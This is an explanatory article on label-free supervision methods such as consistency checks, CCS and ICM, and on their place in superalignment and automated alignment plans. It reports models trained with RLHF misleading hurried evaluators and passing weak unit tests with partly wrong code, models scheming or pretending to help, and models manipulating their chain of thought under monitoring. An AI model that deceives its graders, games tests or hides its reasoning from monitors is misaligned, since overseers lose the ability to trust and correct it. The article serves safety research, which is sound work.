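# Label-free supervision in plans for overseeing superhuman AI

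## What label-free supervision is and when overseers would need it

Label-free supervision means training or checking an AI model on a task without having correct answers for that task. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "spam" for an email or "wrong" for a pupil's solution to an algebra problem. Developers normally need many labels to shape how a language model behaves, and people supply them either directly or through a second model that imitates their judgments. Label-free methods instead use information from the model itself, such as how its answers to related questions fit together, or patterns in its internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Much of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety researchers, who expect models to become better at some tasks than the people grading them.

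### Training on human feedback, and where it weakens

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since both occur in internet text. Developers then train it further, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. People rate a sample of the model's outputs. Because asking a person about every output would cost too much, the developers train a reward model to score outputs as those people would. Then they adjust the assistant until its outputs score higher.

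The training optimizes the assistant for the reward model's score. That score is a proxy for human approval, which is a proxy for correctness. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, the assistant can gain approval without its outputs becoming more correct.

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects human evaluators' judgments. They gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the outputs (14.3 percentage points more for programs), but correctness hardly changed. On the reading task, with one of the two reward models, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models were small by present standards, and the evaluators were limited by time rather than by knowing less than the model. The study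 is therefore a stand-in for the case that worries safety researchers, in which the model knows more than its evaluators. I think most would agree that it is a fair stand-in, because hurried graders and outclassed graders both end up judging an answer by how it looks.

Labellers may also mark down correct answers that they can't follow, a problem that the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) covers. When they do, training holds back the model's abilities. Leike (2023) graphed the general expectation in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks that AI can do keeps rising, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. RLHF should start to fail about where the two lines cross.

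One response is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In Leike's example, a model writes a whole code base. A person will miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a line and an input that breaks it, the person can check that claim fairly easily. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tasks than the assistant did alone or than they did without it.

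The term covers shortages of both human time and human skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition, about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and a 2022 one, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Graders may have the skill to check work but not the time. For example, Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles at once on October 6, 2026, and that its models had spent about three hours on each result. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier lab running scalable oversight protocols in production.

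The other response is to rely less on graders and more on the model's latent knowledge, which is information it represents internally, whether or not its answers reflect it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that base models have already learned rich representations of truthfulness, mathematical correctness and helpfulness, so further training only has to bring these out. If that is right, a shortage of good labels matters less than it seems to.

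### Three supervision situations

How much less depends on which labels people can still give.

Sometimes overseers can label the hard task but make many errors. The evaluators who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were wrong 45.7% of the time after RLHF, which is close to chance. Bad labels still carry some information, and a strong model trained on them can outperform its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. A team that included Leike, Sutskever and Wu studied this effect because they expect people to be weak supervisors of superhuman models.

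In other cases, people can label only easier tasks. A teacher may mark school algebra without error but be unable to judge a research proof. The overseer then has accurate labels for the easy tasks and has to hope that training on them carries over to the hard ones (easy-to-hard generalization).

In the remaining situation, people have no usable labels for the task or for anything close enough to it. An example is using one model to detect other AI systems breaking the law in ways that humans would not notice, so nobody can assemble a set of known cases to train on.

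Real projects will often mix these. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which experimenters have a base model, hard examples without labels, and much easier examples with labels. Purely unsupervised methods may use only the hard examples, easy-to-hard methods only the easy ones, and hybrids both. The experimenters are not allowed to know what share of the hard examples is true or which distracting features the examples contain, because a real overseer would not know these things.

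Researchers testing label-free methods still score them against true labels that they have held back, and they can hardly avoid doing so. Leike said in a talk that he wanted test tasks that come from the real world, defeat unaided people, and have a ground truth (correct answers, whether or not anyone overseeing the model knows them), but that the last requirement conflicts with the other two. The measured successes of label-free methods therefore come from tasks where somebody had the answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues warn that on a task with no ground truth, a method can fail without anyone noticing until something goes badly wrong.

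### Tasks that supply their own answers

Plenty of very hard tasks escape all this, because something other than a human grader supplies the ground truth.

A proof checker is the clearest case. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Its model Claude wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of Claude's proof, but nobody has to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician already leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code on a 96-core machine, ran a checking tool on it and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

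Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks fine but is trivially false, because it lets the variables be zero. Of the about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading a proof, but one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions.

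Unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output, can check software, but only for the cases they cover. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. In training, they rewarded it for passing only the two simplest, because their human evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests each. The model learned to produce partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. A later outcome can also show whether an answer was right. Leike gives the example of chess, where anyone can see who won without understanding the strategy. He contrasts this with economic policy, where the outcome arrives late and people still argue about what caused it.

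Choosing a research direction is an even harder case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at tasks of judgment than at coding. It also reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. No program could have scored those designs, but the staff could judge them, so the task had usable, if expensive, labels. Overseers need label-free supervision when no automatic check exists and human judgment is no longer reliable. This covers fewer tasks than "everything without a unit test", though the number should grow as models improve.

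### Four uses of an unlabeled signal

An overseer can use an unlabeled signal for different purposes, and some of them need a far more reliable signal than others.

The most modest use is testing a finished model with a consistency check, in which an evaluator asks the model related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Similarly, a diner who adds up the items on a restaurant bill and gets a different total knows there is a mistake somewhere, even without having seen the menu prices.

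Using label-free supervision to produce training labels is more ambitious than using it for tests. The developer has the model label a set of examples, searches for the set of labels that fit together best, and trains on it. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues, works this way. No one checks the labels against known answers, so mistakes can be treated as fact and trained into the model. This makes errors more serious than in testing, where an evaluator can take a second look at a failed result.

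If people have supplied labels and some are bad, the label-free signal can help to clean or weight them. An online shopper does this when a one-star review reads "perfect, bought a second one". The shopper still relies mostly on the stars, but ignores those that contradict the text of the review. This use fits the situation where people label the hard task but make errors.

A researcher can also read the model's internal states instead of relying on its answers, which may not reflect them. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 method, fits a probe without labels by looking for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values.

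### Three linked claims

All four uses lean, to some degree, on the idea that true answers fit together. A small example gives a feel for how far that goes. Suppose a model answers yes or no to three claims about a bridge:

- A: The bridge opened before 1900.
- B: The bridge opened in 1900 or later.
- C: The bridge opened before 1950.

Two rules link the claims: exactly one of A and B is true, and if A is true then C is true. An overseer who knows nothing about the bridge can apply both rules to all eight combinations of true and false answers.

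| A | B | C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | Out: A and B cannot both be true |
| yes | yes | no | Out: A and B cannot both be true |
| yes | no | yes | Stands: opened before 1900 |
| yes | no | no | Out: A requires C |
| no | yes | yes | Stands: opened from 1900 to 1949 |
| no | yes | no | Stands: opened in 1950 or later |
| no | no | yes | Out: A or B must be true |
| no | no | no | Out: A or B must be true |

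The check rules out five of the eight possible answer patterns. If the model gives one of those five, the overseer learns without any labels that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. The overseer learns much less from a pass, because a model that answered by tossing coins would pass three times in eight.

Checking more claims for consistency makes random answers easier to detect. Take ten claims of the form "the bridge opened before 1850", "before 1860" and so on up to 1940. Only eleven of the 1,024 possible answer patterns are consistent, so random answers would almost never pass. But the number of consistent patterns has also risen, from three to eleven. Each gives a different period in which the bridge could have opened, and the overseer can't tell which is right by logic alone. That requires outside evidence, such as a dated photograph.

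A model that is wrong about every claim can also pass the check. If the bridge opened in 1880, the correct answers to the original three claims are yes, no, yes, but the exact reverse, no, yes, no, passes too. Unsupervised probes have a similar ambiguity. A direction that separates statements from their negations has two ends, and either could mean "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better, which requires some ground truth.

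A mistake that many people share is a more likely problem than perfect reversal. If the bridge opened in 1932 but every guidebook gives 1890, a model that learned from the guidebooks will answer questions about the opening date wrongly but consistently, and its answers about the architect's age and the price of the steel will be just as consistent. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* gives this as a reason to doubt that simple label-free methods will elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models, because some false human beliefs are consistent and prominent in the training text.

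People can also be consistent and wrong. In their elicitation study, Wen and colleagues gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. The annotators' labels perfectly followed the rule that if post A is more likely to be the man's, post B is not, but they were right 53.8% of the time on the training examples.

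## What superalignment and automated-alignment plans ask of it

The best-known plan for supervising AI beyond human ability is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). In it, Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced a team to work on "superalignment", their name for the problem of aligning AI much smarter than humans. They gave themselves four years to solve it, and OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

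Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human ability that could propose ideas and run experiments, and then use it on an enormous scale. They did not expect people to align a superintelligence directly. In an interview that month, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the system would first work out how to align a better version of itself. That version would do the same for its successor, and eventually one of them would be able to work on aligning superintelligence. He hoped to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people spent all their time on the last 1%, and the AI did its share almost instantly, they would get through about 100 times as much research.

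People would then have to align only one model themselves, the first automated researcher. OpenAI divided this job into training, validation and testing. For training on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, it proposed scalable oversight and the study of generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks nobody can supervise. For validation, it planned automated searches for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the network. To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI did not mention consistency checks or unsupervised elicitation, which the team added a few months later as part of its work on generalization.

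### Where people would lack labels

Leike divided the automated researcher's work into engineering and judgment. Engineering includes coding and running experiments, and a program can score much of this work against known answers. Judgment covers questions such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike told Filan that these questions have no ground truth. OpenAI could ask alignment researchers to label examples, but these researchers are scarce and expensive, and they disagree about so much that some of their labels would have to be wrong.

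Quantity is a separate problem. Leike imagined an automated workforce equal to millions of people, and no human team could read everything it produced.

Validation needs a different sort of label, one that records whether a model is honest or deceptive. Leike wanted to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that pretends to help while it pursues something else. The two may behave identically when observed, so a person can't label them by reading transcripts. OpenAI's researchers can label the models they deliberately misaligned, because they know which ones those are. But a method that catches those models won't necessarily catch one that became deceptive on its own.

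No one can label the final verdict that the next model is safe, either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, considers a version of the plan in which each generation of AI researchers helps to estimate the probability that the next is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Testing this directly would mean putting the new model where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests and probes, and have to judge how relevant each result is to whether the model is scheming.

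They also have to combine the results, which is difficult because the errors are correlated. Suppose ten studies find no scheming, and each had an even chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss a scheming model about once in a thousand times. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it half the time. Agreement between copies of one model is a tempting signal that is easy to collect without labels, but it has the same problem. Copies share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

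Leike's partial answer was to plant errors. A person or a model inserts a subtle bug into a piece of code, which need not be perfect. The experimenters then know which version is worse without knowing how good the original was. They train one copy of the model to tell the two versions apart and ask another to write critiques. If the trained copy spots the bug in, say, 90% of cases but the critiques mention it in only 40%, the model can detect many problems that it isn't reporting. Leike called the difference between these two rates the discriminator-critique gap. Filan objected that the trained copy might learn to spot only what looks like a problem to people. Leike replied that people could check the reason one version was worse, which is easier than finding the flaw. But he conceded that "ground truth" was the wrong term for labels of this kind.

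Leike also thought the trained copy might need few labels. In an idealized case, which he said isn't really how networks work, a single neuron records whether code is bad, and the researchers only have to find it. Each correct label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so 30 labels would be enough to pick one neuron out of a billion.

### The weak-to-strong paper's place in the plan

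In its first paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 2023), OpenAI's Superalignment team used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and trained large models on the small models' labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The same method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, which is used to train reward models.

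The paper's Appendix G explains how this fits into the superalignment plan. Once a model can automate machine learning research, people align it with the best methods they have, validate it, and set it to work on aligning much smarter systems. The team hoped to use weak-to-strong generalization, one of those methods, to draw out a few specific abilities, such as judging whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, or whether a piece of code has a security hole. If the model's judgment proved robust enough, developers could turn it into a reward model and train other systems against it. If not, researchers could still question the model by hand, as an "oracle". Questioning by hand requires much less robustness, because training against a reward model amounts to an automated search for its mistakes.

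Unlabeled signals supplement the weak labels here. Many different rules can fit a set of weak labels about equally well, including the rule "say what the weak supervisor would say". The team therefore listed properties of the right rule that researchers may be able to measure without ground truth. The rule should contradict the weak labels where they are wrong. It should be salient, meaning that the model already represents it strongly, so training has to change little. It should also be consistent, both logically and across differently worded prompts. In appendix G, the team added that researchers would ideally elicit several related concepts and verify that the answers agree.

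The team also listed the plan's assumptions and warned that they may not hold. One is that pretrained base models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will have no reason to deceive anyone. Another is that a concept such as honesty will be natural to the model, and that the model will extend it to hard cases in a way people would endorse if they understood as much as the model does. A third is that the elicited concept will either withstand optimization or not need to. Purely label-free methods depend on these assumptions at least as heavily as weak-to-strong training does, because they have no labels to pull the model back toward the concept people meant. The team also assumed that somewhat superhuman models will be around for long enough before superintelligence arrives, that they will be good enough to finish the alignment work, and that nobody will need to settle hard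 questions about human values first.

Appendix F discusses how to study a problem that does not exist yet. The team advised researchers to make their experiments resemble the future case as closely as possible, list the remaining differences, and vary the setup to see which ones matter. It also advised against techniques that depend on people being better judges than the model. For example, prompting a model with a few examples encourages it to predict useful human text, whereas the team hoped that fine-tuning would encourage it to output what it knows, however it represents that knowledge. The team counted practical usefulness as some evidence of progress, and suggested aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision as a milestone. But it thought that alignment researchers too often put usefulness today ahead of methods that will scale.

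### Combinations with scalable oversight

That month, Leike explained in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* how the two approaches might work together. He wrote that either could be enough on its own if it worked perfectly. He expected to use both, in a mix that would depend on engineering details.

Several of his combinations use scalable oversight to get better labels and weak-to-strong training to make better use of them. People might rate a model's outputs with an AI assistant's help, and developers would then train their most powerful model on those ratings as the reward model. Or people might judge debates between AI systems, and the most powerful model would learn to extend their judgments to new debates. Developers could also break a task into smaller and smaller parts and use a weak-to-strong reward model only for the parts they can't break down further.

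Developers could also change the order, either using weak-to-strong training on the model that does the work and then putting that model into a scalable oversight procedure, or doing the reverse. They could also divide the tasks, using scalable oversight for whatever people can supervise with help and generalization for the rest, such as tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it or where there is very little data.

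All of these start from human judgments, so none is entirely label-free, but an unlabeled signal could improve the weak-to-strong step in any of them. Leike noted that the team had not yet studied whether a weak-to-strong reward model remains reliable when developers train another model against it, which matters for most of the list.

In two of his proposals, developers train a model with one method and validate it with the other. They could train it with scalable oversight and then score it with a weak-to-strong reward model that played no part in the training. Or they could train it against the weak-to-strong reward model and then see whether people with an AI assistant find problems in the trained model's behavior. He had told Filan that he wanted to keep validation separate from training because training doesn't directly select a model for passing a test that developers hold back, so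 a pass is more informative. He said easy-to-hard generalization could be used for either training or validation. Developers might supervise a model on easy problems and use what it learned there to cross-check its behavior on hard ones.

Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training are less independent of each other than one would like, because both begin with human judgments. A mistake that people make with or without assistance could get past both. Checks that use no labels could help catch such mistakes. Leike wanted to add several, including logical consistency and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), arguing that every additional check makes lying harder. He was reluctant to rely on generalization alone where nobody can evaluate the result, calling this a "leap of faith".

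### How far beyond human level

Leike also estimated how much more capable than people a model could be before these methods stopped working. He measured this in effective pretraining compute, roughly the compute used in a model's initial training, adjusted for better algorithms. His target was models less than about four orders of magnitude above human level, or up to 10,000 times the compute. He put superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude above human level, or over 10 billion times the compute, and the automated researcher would have to handle the range in between.

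He thought refinements of existing techniques could plausibly cover four orders of magnitude. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one, and people's ability to evaluate better work than they can produce should cover at least one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would then have to cover only the remaining one or two.

Leike had some evidence for the middle part of this sum. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, the labellers' ability to evaluate answers was about two to three orders of magnitude of compute ahead of their ability to write them. As another example, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization, but when his colleague Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing.

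On this budget, one extra order of magnitude from a label-free method would be a real contribution, even if the method didn't bring out everything a superintelligence knows. But Leike called the figure of four an educated guess and said it might be too low because models' abilities are uneven. GPT-4 would have beaten anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms alignment researchers at every task they do will be far ahead of them at many, and so may be more than four orders of magnitude above human level. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI needs to surpass people in only some abilities to become very useful or very dangerous, and that its capabilities become harder to measure as it surpasses people in more of them.

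### What became of the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. Arb Research, a consultancy, listed several OpenAI safety teams in its 2025 survey of safety work, including one called Alignment, but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. OpenAI also had a "mission alignment" team from September 2024, but TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company later disbanded it and moved its members to other roles.

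Leike continued the work at Anthropic. He and Burns, who both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on the 2025 elicitation study that introduced ICM, a method that needs no supervisor's labels. The weak-to-strong paper's metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the accuracy gap that a method closes between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues report that by 2026 AI agents were doing research to raise PGR.

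OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher. Pachocki ranks building one and working with it on the alignment problem as the company's top priority. The four-year deadline that Leike and Sutskever set themselves falls in July 2027.

### What current plans assign to unlabeled signals

UK AISI gives label-free supervision a more explicit role than any of the large AI developers do. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* names "consistency training" as a research area, with ICM as the main example. AISI wants to extend it to long tasks such as advising on experimental design, where feedback comes only after the experiment has been run. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* groups consistency training with debate as a kind of scalable oversight. This stretches the term, since consistency training, unlike debate, has no human judge to help. But both are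 meant to provide a training signal on tasks too hard for people to label.

AISI presents all this as something to investigate and lists many open questions. For a short question, the related questions to check for consistency are fairly obvious, such as a claim's negation or an "if" statement's contrapositive. For a long research task, the model would have to discover which questions are relevant, and nobody knows whether consistency on any fixed number of them ensures consistency overall. AISI also asks whether the method could correct a model that starts out misaligned, and notes that some methods of this kind could cause misalignment. It cites the weak-to-strong paper's finding that consistency methods often gave no useful signal for reward models, and would like researchers to try newer consistency methods on reward models. More generally, UK AISI's alignment team plans to sketch the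 argument that a given approach would make AI safe, and then look for flaws in it.

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at AISI, name generalization and scalable oversight as the two main candidates for training automated researchers on tasks that people judge badly. They don't discuss label-free methods, and they don't treat either candidate as ready. For example, training on an easier substitute task works only if researchers can predict how the model will generalize or can evaluate the hard task itself.

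Anthropic's clearest public statement is a list of things it would like other people to work on. The company compiled Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in 2025 from its researchers' suggestions, and it says that it lacks the capacity to pursue many of them. The list is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's own priorities, but unlabeled signals appear in it three times:

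- Developers might improve weak-to-strong training by penalizing a model for inconsistent answers.
- Honest answers might share some recognizable structure inside the model, in which case people could tell whether it believes what it says without knowing the right answer themselves.
- Anomaly detection could flag unusual internal activity without any examples of the misbehavior it is looking for. People would then inspect and label what it found.

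Anthropic also worries that a capable model will learn to exploit its graders' systematic errors, as the RLHF study by Wen and colleagues suggests it might. It wants methods that use the model's own knowledge to construct a more accurate reward. A consistency signal is an obvious candidate, though Anthropic doesn't single it out.

Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025, and the Arb survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists it as the company's public alignment agenda. The paper mentions weak-to-strong generalization and CCS together, as ways to avoid the need for better human oversight. They appear beside debate and other forms of "amplified oversight", Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. The survey lists teams at the company for amplified oversight, interpretability and automated alignment research, among others,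 but none for unsupervised elicitation.

OpenAI's 2026 documents give label-free supervision no role. Pachocki describes two main ways of training models to be aligned. In the first, a grader, usually an AI, rewards actions that follow a written specification. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. The second uses selected data to bring out the better tendencies that the model learned in pretraining. It resembles unsupervised elicitation, but people choose the data and there is no consistency signal. Pachocki warns that further training on very hard goals can undo the effect of this second method.

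OpenAI has mainly checked whether any of this has worked by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI avoids training on the reasoning itself so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. This is the same distinction Leike draws between training and validation. But Pachocki says the company can rely on this method less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing their reasoning out.

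OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment training and security as safeguards. The alignment training includes better reward models and training for honesty. The monitoring begins with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, and it uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained these classifiers with labels. In July, OpenAI also reported turning real failures into new evaluations, so that improving on them made deployed models safer. No developer discussed here has publicly based its plan mainly on label-free supervision, though companies may use methods they haven't described.

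| Plan | Date | Role given to unlabeled signals | What it relies on instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: superalignment | July 2023 | None mentioned | Scalable oversight, generalization, automated searches for problems, tests on misaligned models |
| Superalignment team's first paper | December 2023 | Consistency and salience help to select the right generalization | Weak labels |
| *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* | December 2023 | Consistency checks on what a model claims | Weak labels and scalable oversight, each able to validate the other |
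| Anthropic: recommended directions | 2025 | Aid to weak-to-strong training, test of honesty, anomaly detection | Scalable oversight, evaluations, monitoring and control |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | CCS mentioned as a way around better human oversight | Amplified oversight, with interpretability and monitoring |
| UK AISI: research agenda | 2025 | Consistency training is a named research area | A broad portfolio that includes debate and control |
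| Bowkis and colleagues | May 2026 | None mentioned | Generalization and scalable oversight, both with unsolved problems |
| Pachocki and OpenAI | August–September 2026 | None mentioned | AI graders, selected training data, chain-of-thought and activation monitoring, security |

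## The case for label-free elicitation as a central method

Collin Burns, then a PhD student at Berkeley, made the best-known case for giving label-free methods a central role in a December 2022 essay. It accompanied *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced CCS. Burns thought approaches built on human oversight, such as debate, had a reasonable chance of working. But he wanted many more people to work on alternatives, because he expected human feedback to stop being useful once models knew more than the people grading them.

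His example was a future GPT model that predicts news articles well from their publication dates, even dates that haven't arrived yet. Such a model would contain a lot of knowledge about the world that no person has, but nobody could say how to get it out, even in principle.

### Why leave out the labels

Burns worried about how to test a solution in advance. In 2022, researchers only had language models at or below human level. A method that trains on human labels may work on those models only because people can label the questions correctly, so its success is poor evidence that it will work once the questions are too hard for people to label.

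A probe trained on human labels may only have learned what the labellers would say. A high score on checkable questions can't rule this out, because the labellers are mostly right about those. Every mistake in the labels also pushes the probe further toward their opinion. A method without labels doesn't have this built-in reason to fail on questions that people can't answer, because it handles them the same way as questions that people can. Researchers can score it on questions with known answers and treat the result as evidence about the others.

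Burns meant "without labels" strictly and ruled out the model's own answers too, which left only its activations. A base model's answer is a prediction of what a person would write, so using it brings human error back in. ICM, which uses a base model's predictions to choose labels, would not meet this standard.

He had several reasons to think that activations might be enough. Tracking whether a text is true should help a model predict what comes next, because an accurate passage will probably continue accurately. Networks also tend to store useful features in a simple form, often as a direction in the space of activations. In older models that represented words as lists of numbers, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave something close to "queen". Truth also has logical properties that few other features share, so researchers could search for a feature with those properties.

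Later work supports the idea that language models represent truth as a simple direction in their activations. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark showed in 2024 that this approximately holds for large language models, and Li and colleagues had already made models more truthful by shifting activations along such a direction.

But Burns pointed out that human error can also enter through the text a model learns from, which weakens his own argument. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", whereas a superhuman model might also represent its own judgment of what is true. If so, a method that succeeded in 2022 had found the first representation, and researchers would have to show separately that it could find the second.

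### How CCS works

CCS is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still the simplest complete example of a label-free method. It starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?"

The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", to form a contrast pair. Exactly one of the two statements is true, and they don't need to know which. They run the language model on both and record its activations at the end of each.

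The activations in a pair differ in two main ways. One statement is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that picked up the second difference would be useless, so the researchers remove it through normalization. They average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" statements. Afterwards the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

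Next comes a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change. Training only adjusts the probe's weights, in order to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

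Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements. The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term, confidence, discourages this because it is small only when at least one probability is close to 0.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Other pairs of probabilities give quite different results:

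| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probably no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as a yes because it is above 0.5.

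But nothing in the loss identifies which end of the probe's scale means "true". Reversing all of the probe's weights turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The reversed probe sorts the questions into the same two groups but swaps their names. In this example it even has a slightly lower loss, but only because the confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses a later version of the loss that treats the two ends alike. Under that version, both probes have a loss of 0.02.

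Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring both namings against the true answers and reporting the better one, which uses labels only for one yes-or-no choice per test. They also described a way to make this choice without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. Exactly one of the two is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and the group the probe puts that sentence in must be the false one. This works in principle if the model also represents the truth of combined sentences. In practice, researchers have kept using labels. Wen and colleagues also reported the better of the two directions when they compared CCS with ICM, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses its training labels to choose the direction.

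### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, picking the likelier ending of a story and answering factual questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without worked examples. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so the researchers shifted the cutoff until each answer came up half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

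| Method | Average accuracy over five models |
| --- | --- |
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% |
| Zero-shot prompting, adjusted | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS beat the adjusted prompts by 4 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the labelled probe's lead over them. The gain varied widely between models. It was 12.7 points on T5, but on RoBERTa CCS did 2.2 points worse than prompting. Without T5, the average gain would have been just under 2 points. Accuracy on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that generates text the way most chat assistants do, was 61.7%, where guessing would get 50%. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an early critique, objected that the headline gain was too small.

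The main goal, however, was to find out whether statements could be classified as true or false from unlabeled activations at all, not to beat prompts. Burns had been unsure whether anyone could do this, and the average accuracy of 71.2% was well above chance. Choosing the better of two directions gives CCS some unfair help, because its score on a test can never fall below 50%, unlike a prompted model's.

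In an experiment closer to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the list and answer wrongly while its activations still contained the right answer. The list had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

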